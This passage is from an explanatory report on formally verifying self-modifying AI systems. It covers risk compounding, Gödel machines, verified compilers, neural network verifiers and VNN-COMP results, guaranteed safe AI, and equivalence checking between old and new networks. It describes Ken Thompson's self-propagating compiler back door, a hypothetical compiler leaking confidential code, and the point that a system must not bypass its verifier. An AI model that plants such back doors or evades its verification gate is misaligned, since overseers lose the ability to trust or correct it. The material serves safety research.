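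1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a billion independent modifications each have a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. To keep the total below 1%, the probability for each modification would have to be about 10^-11 or less. By the rule of three, testing to that standard takes about 3 × 10^11 trials without a failure, and the developer would have to repeat them for every modification. Risk does not accumulate this way with valid proofs, because if the axioms are true, a billion proofs are as reliable as one. In an online discussion of his work with Herreshoff, Yudkowsky set the target probability of catastrophe for some modifications as low as 10^-100.

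A critic in the same discussion replied that statistics can give extreme confidence if the question has the right structure. Showing that two averages differ by at most 0.01, with an error probability of 10^-100, takes far fewer than 10^100 samples. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives about 4.6 million independent tasks. The critic also argued that a problem with no structure for statistics to use will not have enough for a proof either.

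Yudkowsky answered that he would accept such a statistical guarantee if its assumptions were true, but that meeting this condition would probably be the difficulty. The tasks would have to come from the distribution that the system will face in use, matching it as precisely as the claimed confidence requires. The critic's example also concerns an average, which can hide a rare and catastrophic fault, so it does not resolve Yudkowsky's original worry.

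Proofs have a version of the same weakness, because their axioms have to be true. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms misdescribe the hardware or the goal, all the proofs that rely on the faulty part share that risk, and it stays at 1% however many modifications the system makes. Schmidhuber accepts that real hardware makes errors and suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should treat its theorems as true only with some probability. To reach very low failure rates, Yudkowsky suggested combining the small error rates of individual transistors with a proof that the program still works if any single instruction goes wrong.

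The sum also assumes that each failure is final, which is reasonable for a change that corrupts the system's goals and then spreads. If developers can detect a bad change and restore the old version, a thousand small errors may do very little harm. Yampolskiy describes an intermediate case, in which bugs that do not affect performance are hard to notice, so they can accumulate over generations until together they break the system or impair its judgement of new versions.

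### A claim of general impossibility

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that proof faces a much more fundamental obstacle than the effort it takes. The preprint considers general systems, meaning those that can compute anything a computer can and can modify themselves without restriction. It concludes that such a system can have a certificate that it will stay safe only if its behaviour has stopped changing.

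For a fixed system, the argument rests on three theorems. Rice's theorem rules out a universal test over infinitely many inputs. Gödel's theorem implies that some safe systems cannot be proved safe. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, from 1950, is included to answer the objection that all real hardware is finite. It states that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure, so no single algorithm can verify safety for finite machines of every size.

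None of the three results rules out the proofs a developer would want. The system runs on one machine, or on machines up to some known size, so the developer doesn't need a certificate that covers finite machines of every size. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can in principle decide whether a fixed finite system is safe, though the computation may be infeasible.

In the central new theorem, self-modification is represented by an update rule, an algorithm that turns any program into its next version. If the rule meets certain conditions, chiefly that it makes at least one safe program unsafe, then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update changes that program's safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status, and it appears to be correct.

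The preprint then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to be safe will still be safe after the update. This stronger conclusion does not follow, as the preprint's own example shows. In the example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input. The update keeps the program's answer to the input 0 and makes it run forever on every other input. The update makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm can always answer "no" for a program already known to be safe. No algorithm can decide whether the program was safe to begin with, but the stronger conclusion assumes this is already known.

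The conclusion does hold for other update rules. Suppose that a program is safe if it answers the input 0, and that the update makes the new version treat each input as the old version treated the next one up. The new version is then safe only if the old version answers the input 1, which no algorithm can decide for every program. Developers can avoid such update rules, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply if the system may make only a small, fixed set of changes that preserve safety, although this restriction somewhat reduces its capacity to improve.

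Another theorem in the preprint states that any verifier that checks a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs, and never rejects a system that behaves correctly on them, will approve some system that misbehaves on other inputs. This is true of tests, but the preprint extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, on the grounds that no algorithm can inspect behaviour on infinitely many inputs. A proof checker doesn't need to inspect behaviour on each input, because it reads the program's text and a proof about it. For example, a few lines of algebra can show that adding a whole number to itself always gives an even result, without running the program on any input.

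The preprint also argues that using one general system to supervise another only moves the problem, because the supervisor would need a supervisor too. This argument assumes that each supervisor is itself general and keeps modifying itself, but a proof checker can be a small, fixed program that isn't general. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a similar arrangement, in which the system must supply a proof that an action is safe before taking it, and objects that this would block safe actions whose proofs are too long. Blocking safe actions is a real drawback, but it doesn't make the guarantee impossible.

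### Compilers that compile themselves

Verified compilers are a working example of software whose proof of correctness still holds when the software is repeatedly applied to itself. A compiler translates a program from the language that people write into the machine code that a processor runs. Its specification, that the translated program must behave as the original does, is unusually clear. Engineers verify a compiler by proving, with the help of proof-checking software, that it meets this specification for every program it accepts.

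A compiler is itself a program, so it can translate its own source text. If the compiler makes programs faster, the new copy will run faster. The original theorem covers this translation like any other, so the new copy behaves as its source text prescribes and is also a correct compiler. By induction, so is every later copy. CakeML, a verified compiler, has compiled itself in this way. The better-known CompCert cannot, because it compiles C but is written in another language.

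Rice's theorem is not an obstacle because the compiler only applies translations that people have already proved safe, so it does not have to determine whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. The compiler also avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem, since the proof system is outside the loop and the compiler does not have to check its successors' proofs.

The induction guarantees only that behaviour stays the same, so speed may stop rising. Yampolskiy describes an optimising compiler that might gain 20% in speed the first time it optimises itself, 3% the second time and nothing after a few more. For larger gains, someone has to write new optimisations and prove each one correct. Yampolskiy suspects that proving a slightly modified program correct again is easier than writing a proof from scratch. Future compilers may also have to search huge numbers of alternative translations in parallel,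 and engineers have done little of this in verified compilers.

A proof that a compiler is correct has to cover its machine code as well as its source text. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how a programmer could make a compiler insert a back door whenever it translates a certain program. The programmer also makes the compiler copy this trick into each new version of itself, then deletes the trick from the source text. Anyone who reads the source finds nothing wrong, but every later version of the compiler still inserts the back door.

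Even a complete proof covers only the properties stated in the specification. Suppose a compiler runs as a shared service and a program has several equally correct translations. The specification allows any of them, so the compiler could reveal another customer's confidential code through its choice without violating the theorem. Its response time could leak information too. Engineers can close some of these gaps by proving that neither the choice nor the timing depends on secret data, but they have to think of the danger first.

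A learned system can use this kind of proof for some of its changes. A verified compiler could make a network run faster and guarantee that its outputs stay the same, provided that the specification also fixes how the arithmetic rounds. But requiring unchanged outputs is the wrong specification for new weights, because retraining is supposed to change the outputs.

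## Proving properties of a neural network over a whole region of inputs

A developer who retrains a network may want some properties of its outputs to hold in every version. An image classifier, for example, should not change its answer when every pixel changes by an amount too small to see. Neural network verifiers are programs that try to prove such properties. They use the network's weights to calculate limits on its outputs across a whole region of inputs, so a single calculation can cover far more inputs than anyone could test.

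### Specifications and verifiers

Most of the networks that verifiers handle alternate weighted sums with ReLU units (rectified linear units). A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

relu(z) = max(0, z).

The unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. A network of such units is piecewise linear, and the pieces meet where a unit switches on or off.

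A specification consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet throughout it. The most common kind, robustness, requires the correct class to keep the highest score when each pixel value in a given image changes by at most ε. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, the region contains 3^3072 images, or about 10^1466. A verifier treats the pixel values as real numbers, so its proof covers all of these images and all the values in between.

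A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample (an input in the region that breaks the condition) or no answer. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete one also reaches a proof or a counterexample in every case, given enough time, but for a large network that can be longer than anyone could wait. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes PyRAT, a French verifier whose developers claim it is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

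### Bounds for a network with two units

Consider the function

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each part can take.

1. Since x lies in [0, 2], relu(x) also lies in [0, 2].
2. Since x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], relu(x − 1) lies in [0, 1].
3. The difference is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

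The interval [−1, 2] is sound because it contains every value that f can take, but it is too wide. It proves that f never exceeds 3, but not that f never exceeds 1.5, although both are true. Interval arithmetic does not account for both units receiving the same x. The output f could equal −1 only if x were 0 in one unit and 2 in the other.

Splitting the region at x = 1 gives the true range, [0, 1]. Below 1, the second unit is off, so f(x) = x, which runs from 0 to 1. Above 1, both units are on, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The verifier has to keep these formulas to get the exact answer, because interval arithmetic on the upper half would still give [0, 2].

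Linear bound propagation keeps formulas without splitting. The first unit is never off by more than a single point in this region, so the verifier can replace relu(x) with x. The second unit is undecided, meaning that it is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. The verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

a(x − 1) ≤ relu(x − 1) ≤ x/2, for any slope a between 0 and 1.

Subtracting the upper line from x gives f(x) ≥ x/2, which is never below 0. Subtracting the lower line gives f(x) ≤ x − a(x − 1). With a = 0 this bound reaches 2, but with a = 1 it is exactly 1. Choosing a = 1 therefore gives [0, 1] without any splitting. In a deeper network, the verifier carries such lines through each layer and can search for the slopes that give the tightest final bounds.

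Other verifiers use shapes that preserve some of the relations between numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* treats these methods as forms of abstract interpretation, a general theory for safely approximating the behavior of computer programs.

A zonotope, for instance, describes several numbers as sums of shared unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) gives an example with two numbers that each range from 0 to 2. Interval arithmetic bounds their sum between 0 and 4. In the zonotope, one unknown appears in the two numbers with opposite signs and cancels when they are added, so the sum lies between 1 and 3.

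### Branch and bound

Linear bounds can still be too loose when several units could each be on or off within the region. The function relu(x − 1) − relu(x − 1) is always zero, but on [0, 2] the best pair of lines only bounds it between −1/2 and 1/2. A verifier could detect an exact duplicate, but trained networks contain many units that overlap only partly, and the looseness in the bounds accumulates over the layers.

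Branch and bound removes the slack by dividing the problem.

1. The verifier calculates bounds for the whole region. If they prove the specification, it stops.
2. If they do not, it searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one.
3. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by cutting the input region or by treating an undecided unit as on in one half and off in the other. It then repeats the process on each half.

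The specification holds for the whole region once the bounds prove it for every piece. In the example, splitting at x = 1 gives one piece where both units are off and another where both are on, and the difference is exactly zero in both pieces.

### Why the worst case is hard

A computer can in principle determine whether a fixed feed-forward ReLU network meets a specification made up of linear conditions, even over a region containing infinitely many inputs. (No algorithm can do this for arbitrary programs.) The network has finitely many units, each either on or off for a given input, so there are finitely many on-off patterns. Within one pattern, the network is a single linear formula, and the inputs that produce the pattern are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can therefore check every pattern for inputs that break the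 specification.

There can be too many patterns to check one by one. With 100 undecided units, there can be up to 2^100 patterns, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion patterns per second would need about 40 trillion years to check that many.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means a computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve a large family of famously hard problems. One is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The proof turns any 3-SAT problem into a question about a network.

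1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.
2. The clause "A or B or not C" becomes 1 − relu(1 − A − B − (1 − C)). For inputs of 0 and 1, this equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.
3. To rule out fractions, the network also calculates relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) for each variable x. This is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between.
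4. One output adds up the clauses and another adds up the penalties for fractions.

The clauses can all be true together exactly when some input maximizes the first output and keeps the second at zero. A verifier that could quickly answer every question about networks could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and typical ones can be much easier. In a small region, many units are stable, meaning they stay on or off throughout, so they need no splitting. Many on/off patterns are also impossible. If a network has two inputs and one layer of 100 units, each unit switches along a straight line, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 pieces, far fewer than the 2^100 conceivable patterns. Bounds can also rule out a huge number of patterns at once.

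Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a tool called ReluSplitter that rewrites a network so that more of its units are undecided, without changing any output. If a self-modifying system makes a change that leaves every output the same, the verifier may still be unable to settle in time a property that it had proved in seconds before the change.

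### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, which together contained 3,618 questions about 553 networks. Each question consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit, typically between 20 seconds and several minutes.

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors, won. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of those questions came from a single benchmark of very small sentence classifiers. Excluding that benchmark, it settled 91%.

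| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

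The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN settled most of its questions in under 20 seconds, though some of them let only a single pixel change. The two vision transformers were about 2,000 times smaller, had only two or three layers, and classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly, but they were much harder to verify. Transformers, the family of networks that includes large language models, use an attention mechanism whose operations are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU unit. The designers of the transformer benchmark had also removed the easy questions.

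SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, shows how much branch and bound contributes. It searched for counterexamples and then tried linear bounds without splitting, on a machine with no graphics processor. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many.

The field is growing, but results from the 2025 and 2026 competitions are hard to compare because the benchmarks changed and each tool's score depends on how it compares with the best one that year. The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks and ranked seven tools. α,β-CROWN also won that year, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The 2026 runner-up was a new verifier called vibecheck. Researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write it over two months, and it settled 92% of the questions in the main track.

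Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this may make the networks less accurate. In one benchmark of classifiers trained this way, α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The first network in the table below is a narrower version of the second, and both had to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel value.

| Network | Correct on ordinary images | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
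|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

Suppose the narrow network is the incumbent and the wide one is the candidate. The candidate is more accurate, but the verifier proved it robust on fewer images. It may still be more robust, because some of the verifier's questions timed out. If all of those had ended in proofs, the candidate would have been proved robust on 74.6% of images and the incumbent on 72.6%. A gate that counts only finished proofs would reject the candidate, perhaps only because it is harder to verify.

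Each proof covers every small change to one test image, but these percentages are statistical estimates of the share of new photographs that would have such a proof. They have the same margin of error as any other average from 10,000 images.

### Wrong answers and rounding

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted wrong answers from eight of the 13 tools in the main track. NeuralSAT gave 94 and α,β-CROWN gave one.

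Agate had 955, largely because a bug invalidated the counterexamples it reported. These totals combine false proofs with invalid counterexamples, so they don't measure how often a tool reported a false property as proved.

The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they count a proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT returned "proved" for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN did so for 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed most of the questions with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. A program that always returned "proved" could also have scored 200. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score here is weak evidence that anyone can verify these transformers reliably.

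Some benchmarks address this problem by including questions with known answers or hidden counterexamples. A stronger remedy would be for each verifier to output a proof that a small, separate program can check. The organisers describe this as a long-term goal. These proofs would matter most for verifiers such as vibecheck, whose code came from an AI system, because nobody would have to trust that code.

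Rounding causes a different kind of error. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In the common double-precision format, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes out as 0, although (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 comes out as 1. The order of additions can differ between processors, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. If the correct class scores only slightly higher than another, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the network as it runs.

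In 2026, the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples that lay outside the specified inputs. If a counterexample's output violated the condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported it received no penalty, but the result did not count against other tools' proofs. In a benchmark on cruise control, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 questions, reporting 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools each found 17 counterexamples. Each of those tools must therefore have found a counterexample to at least one property that α,β-CROWN reported as proved, yet no tool received a penalty. The tolerance rule could explain this.

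A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds at every step, which PyRAT does when it runs on a CPU. A developer can also require the correct class's score to exceed every other class's score by more than the largest possible rounding error. Either way, the proof applies only to the number format it was made for. If the developer later stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, the modified network is a new candidate and needs its own proof.

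### The distance to a large language model

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports that researchers had applied these methods to networks with up to a million neurons and more than thirty layers, mostly to prove the robustness of image classifiers. The largest open language models now have around a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer in VNN-COMP.

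Language models are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. A region around an image has a natural definition because pixel values are numbers that can change slightly, but one word can't change gradually into another. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a complete formal definition of robustness for such inputs as an open problem. A language model also produces one token at a time and takes its own earlier output as input, so a property of a whole answer involves hundreds or thousands of linked runs of the network. If the model is an agent that writes and runs code, the verifier has to account for those programs as well.

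The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP show how researchers currently get around some of these difficulties. One of them helps detect when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden units then labels the list. The researchers generated variations of a sentence, found the smallest box containing the resulting lists, and checked whether the classifier labelled every point in the box correctly. It mislabelled at least one point in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. These failures do not always matter, because a mislabelled point may not correspond to any sentence. Proofs are also limited, since they do not cover the much larger model that produced the numbers, or rewordings that fall outside the box.

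*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* predicts that verifiers will eventually be able to prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters. The results on vision transformers so far provide little evidence for this prediction.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead proposes relating transformers to simpler mathematical machines whose abilities theorists already understand. Such results could show that a certain design can never solve a certain class of problems, whatever its weights. They could therefore rule out some claims about a candidate before anyone trained it, but they would not show that one set of weights is better than another.

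### What a specification can express

Even a perfect verifier would need a precise statement to prove. Robustness near a known image is easy to write down because the developer already has the image and its correct label. The claim that a modified network recognises cats better than the current one is hard to write down, because nobody can define mathematically which photographs show a cat. If a developer had such a definition, they could use it as the classifier. A Gödel machine's axioms would lack the same definition.

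Some jobs have a definition of success that a computer can check. For example, a database can use a network to predict where a record sits in a sorted list. The right position is known for every record, so a developer can specify a maximum error. A candidate with a smaller proven maximum error is better in the worst case, though not necessarily on average. α,β-CROWN settled all 194 questions in the VNN-COMP benchmark that includes these networks. Other VNN-COMP benchmarks use engineering requirements, such as limits on the power flowing through a transmission line.

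Many specifications cover only part of what a network has to do. The collision-avoidance networks have to satisfy ten properties, which rule out certain bad advice in certain situations. A network could satisfy all ten and still give poor advice in other situations. The regions can also be extremely small. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the verifier checks whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre.

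Developers can use another learned system to describe a more realistic set of inputs. In one benchmark, a network generates sheared versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks a classifier on every version the network can generate from a given image within certain limits. The proof then covers a natural kind of change that is hard to write as a formula. But its practical value depends on whether the generator produces the distortions that occur in practice, which only testing can show.

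A verifier can therefore serve as a gate for preserved properties, which rejects new weights unless the verifier proves every item on a fixed list. The developer has to repeat the proofs for each candidate and accept that some good candidates will run out of time. The gate also needs a separate test of performance. (Proofs that compare two networks directly can support somewhat stronger claims.)

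### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious use of verification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework combines a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than proof that harm is impossible.

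The main argument for proof is that testing cannot rule out rare failures or failures that an adversary deliberately provokes, so very dangerous systems need a different kind of evidence. The AI system could write a plan or a simple control program for the verifier to check, so the proof would not have to cover the weights of a huge network. As with a fixed proof checker, the guarantee still holds after any change to the AI system, as long as that system cannot change or bypass the verifier.

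Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so it can tell us about the physical world only as reliably as the model connecting the two. He argued that the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve biology and human behaviour too complex for anyone to model accurately enough, and that even a perfect model would need measurements of the world's current state that nobody can collect. He also doubted that AI would become good enough to solve these problems before it became dangerous.

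Nora Ammann, who worked on the original framework, accepted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the guarantees hold only relative to a model. She defended their use in particular applications with limited specifications, which do not require a formal account of everything people value.

A model used to prove safety can also be less accurate if it is deliberately pessimistic. To prove that a vehicle will stop in time, an engineer needs an upper limit on its braking distance, not the exact friction of every metre of road. Similarly, the interval [−1, 2] for the two-unit network was useful because it included every possible output, even though it was wrong about the details. But if the limits are too wide, the verifier rejects almost everything. Cars can still drive under a pessimistic model of braking, but a verifier using a pessimistic model of biology might have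 to reject nearly every unfamiliar DNA sequence as a possible weapon. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger for engineered diseases than for vehicles.

The framework has worked on a modest scale in a VNN-COMP benchmark on a small drone. The specification requires the drone's controller to return it to a stable state from a given set of starting conditions. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The framework's main weakness is that the proofs show only that the controller stabilises the world model, which in this benchmark is itself a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion. Whether the controller stabilises the real drone depends on how closely the approximation matches it.

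Vibecheck also bears on Dickson's doubt about timing. An AI system wrote most of a leading verifier in two months, so AI can already speed up building proof tools. The harder task in his argument is building a trustworthy world model, and a faster verifier helps little with that.

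## Comparing the old and new networks by formal proof

Teuber, Kern and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) that nobody has fully solved the problem of specifying what a neural network should do. Specifying that a new network should behave like an old one is easier, because the old network's outputs serve as the specification. A proof of equivalence shows that the two networks agree on every input in a region, and the developer does not have to define the right answers.

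### Two definitions of equivalence

Let f stand for the incumbent, g for the candidate and X for a region of inputs. Researchers mostly use two definitions.

- Equivalence within a tolerance ε: for every x in X, each output of g differs from the matching output of f by less than ε.
- Top-1 equivalence: for every x in X, f and g give their highest score to the same class.

Two networks can give nearly the same scores without choosing the same top class, and vice versa. Suppose the incumbent scores a photograph 5.0 for "cat" and 4.9 for "dog", and the candidate scores it 4.9 and 5.0. No score has moved by more than 0.1, but the answer has changed. If the candidate had doubled both scores instead, the answer would be the same even though one score had moved by 5. When every score moves by less than ε, the gap between any two scores changes by less than 2ε. A tolerance of ε therefore guarantees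 the same top class only where the incumbent's top score leads every other score by at least 2ε.

A tolerance suits networks that predict quantities. If a candidate's estimate of a braking distance is always within 0.1 metres of the incumbent's, its error on any input is at most 0.1 metres larger. Top-1 equivalence suits classifiers and rules out negative flips anywhere in the region.

### Why equivalence is hard to prove

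Proving either kind of equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as proving a property of a single network. Finding an input on which the networks disagree is therefore NP-complete, like finding a counterexample for a single network.

Both hardness proofs start with the problem of deciding whether any input in the region makes the output of one network, N, satisfy a given list of linear constraints. They turn this into a problem about two networks.

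For equivalence within a tolerance, *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) uses a network N as the incumbent and N with an encoding of the constraints added as the candidate. One encoding that works adds relu(ε − v) to one of the outputs, where v is the largest amount by which N's output violates any constraint, or zero if it violates none. The two networks then differ by exactly ε where N satisfies every constraint and by less than ε everywhere else, so a proof of equivalence would show that no input makes N's output satisfy every constraint.

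The 2024 paper by Teuber and colleagues settled the question for Top-1 equivalence with a different construction.

1. The incumbent always scores class A higher than class B.
2. The candidate runs N and writes each constraint as a quantity that is negative when the constraint holds. It then calculates d, the largest of these quantities.
3. The candidate gives class A the score d and class B the score −d. It prefers B exactly when d is negative, which happens when every constraint holds.

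The networks disagree on some input exactly when some input satisfies all the constraints. The top class changes only if another score is strictly larger, so the proof also had to show that the question about N stays NP-complete when all its constraints are strict inequalities.

The networks in the second construction have almost nothing in common. A real candidate often starts as a copy of the incumbent and ends with slightly different weights, and a verifier can use this similarity.

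### Tracking the difference

Suppose an update changes one unit from relu(2x) to relu(2.1x), for x between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic on each network separately puts the old output in [0, 2] and the new one in [0, 2.1]. These bounds show only that the difference, new minus old, lies in [−2, 2.1]. For it to equal −2, x would have to be 1 in the old network and 0 in the new one. Differential verification uses the same x for both networks and bounds the difference directly. Here the difference is 2.1x − 2x = 0.1x, which lies in [0, 0.1].

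Linear bound propagation, applied to the two networks side by side, would also find 0.1x in this example because it keeps formulas in x. It does much worse when the units are undecided. For example, if x can range from −1 to 1, the best separate pairs of lines only show that the difference is between −1 and 1.05. Tracking gives [−0.1, 0.1], because the inputs to the two units differ by at most 0.1 and applying ReLU to two numbers never moves them further apart.

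The verifier carries the difference from layer to layer. If an update changes a weight from w to w′, then

new difference = w × (difference so far) + (w′ − w) × (value in the new network).

If the next layer multiplies the output by 3 in the old network and by 3.1 in the new one, the difference on [0, 1] is at most 3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.51, and this bound is exact. Computing a separate interval for each network would only show that the difference lies between −6 and 6.51.

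The verifier classifies each unit in a matching pair of ReLUs as always on, always off or undecided, which gives nine combinations. According to Teuber and colleagues, the difference between the two units' outputs has a linear formula in six of them. The other three, in which at least one unit is undecided and neither is always off, need some slack.

### From ReluDiff to VeryDiff

Brandon Paulsen and colleagues introduced differential verification in 2020 with a tool called ReluDiff, followed that year by the more scalable NeuroDiff. Both tools prove that two networks are equivalent within a tolerance, and they work well when the new network is the old one with its weights stored at lower precision. Teuber and colleagues reported in 2021 that the approach fails completely on networks with different structures and becomes less effective as the difference between the weights grows.

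That paper's own tool, NNEquiv, can compare networks with different structures. It splits the input region into pieces on which the incumbent is linear, then sends each piece through the candidate, splitting it further where necessary. This is inefficient for similar networks because two matching units with slightly different weights switch on at almost the same place, so the tool has to split twice. The slivers between the two splits can also cause numerical errors.

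VeryDiff, the tool from the 2024 paper, combines difference tracking with zonotopes. Teuber and colleagues tested it mainly on pruned networks. To prune a network, a developer removes some units or connections to save computation, and often trains it further afterwards. The table compares how many equivalence proofs each tool found. The speed-ups cover only the questions that both tools settled.

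| Networks | Property | Other tool | Proofs by VeryDiff | Proofs by other tool | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Tolerance | α,β-CROWN | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| Handwritten digits | Tolerance | α,β-CROWN | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Tolerance | NeuroDiff | 169 | 121 | 43 |
| Handwritten digits | Tolerance | NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |
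| Particle jets | Top class, where the incumbent is confident | α,β-CROWN | 77 | 18 | 325 |

The figure of 517 may be too high, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time on those questions refining bounds on individual units. The comparison also dates from 2024, so newer versions of α,β-CROWN may do better. It already found more disagreements than VeryDiff, 110 to 62 on the digit networks. A developer who has to decide quickly about a candidate would benefit from running both tools.

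Much of VeryDiff's advantage comes from difference tracking. Without it, the tool found about a fifteenth as many proofs on the digit networks.

### Protecting confident answers

Tracking the difference does not help with ordinary Top-1 equivalence, and in the experiments it slowed VeryDiff down. Let m be the gap between the incumbent's score for its top class and its score for some other class, and let m′ be the same gap in the candidate. Suppose the verifier proves that the update lowers the gap by at most c, so that

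m′ ≥ m − c.

If the verifier's only information about m is that the class scored highest in the incumbent, m could be zero, and the formula allows m′ to be as low as −c. The candidate might then score the other class higher. This problem affects every form of difference tracking, however the verifier represents its bounds.

The formula becomes useful if m has to be large. Teuber and colleagues therefore proposed δ-Top-1 equivalence, which requires the candidate to choose the same class wherever the incumbent's confidence is at least δ. The confidence comes from the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

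confidence in class k = e^(score of k) / sum of e^(score) over all classes.

If the confidence in the top class is at least δ, every other class has a confidence of at most 1 − δ. The ratio of two confidences is e raised to the gap between their scores, so the gap between the top class and any other is at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). This minimum is about 1.4 for a confidence of 80% and 2.2 for 90%. If an update lowers every gap by at most 2, the candidate will keep every answer the incumbent gave with at least 90% confidence, but it may change answers the incumbent gave with 80% confidence.

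A proof of this kind can cover much more of the input space than small regions around individual images. The particle-jet networks in the table come from work on the Large Hadron Collider, where classifiers must run so fast that physicists want to prune them. For these networks, the regions were boxes spanning a set number of standard deviations of the inputs. α,β-CROWN could give a guarantee for only ten of the candidates, and VeryDiff matched or lowered the required confidence for all ten. For three of them, however, the required confidence was 99.99999% with both tools, so the guarantee protects hardly any of the incumbent's answers.

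The definition also relies on the incumbent's own confidence to indicate where it is reliable. If the incumbent gives a wrong output with high confidence, the candidate has to repeat the mistake to satisfy the definition.

### Starting from the old proof

Often a developer wants the candidate to keep a particular property but allows its outputs to change in other ways. If a verifier has already proved the property for the incumbent, it can use that proof to speed up the proof for the candidate.

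A branch-and-bound proof produces a tree of splits. The root is the whole problem, and the leaves are the pieces that the verifier could settle. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes IVAN, which saves this tree and reuses it to verify the candidate in three steps.

1. It removes splits that barely improved the bounds for the incumbent.
2. It starts with the leaves of the shortened tree and calculates new bounds for each of them with the candidate's weights.
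3. If the bounds at a leaf are too loose, it splits that leaf further, giving preference to the kinds of split that worked well before.

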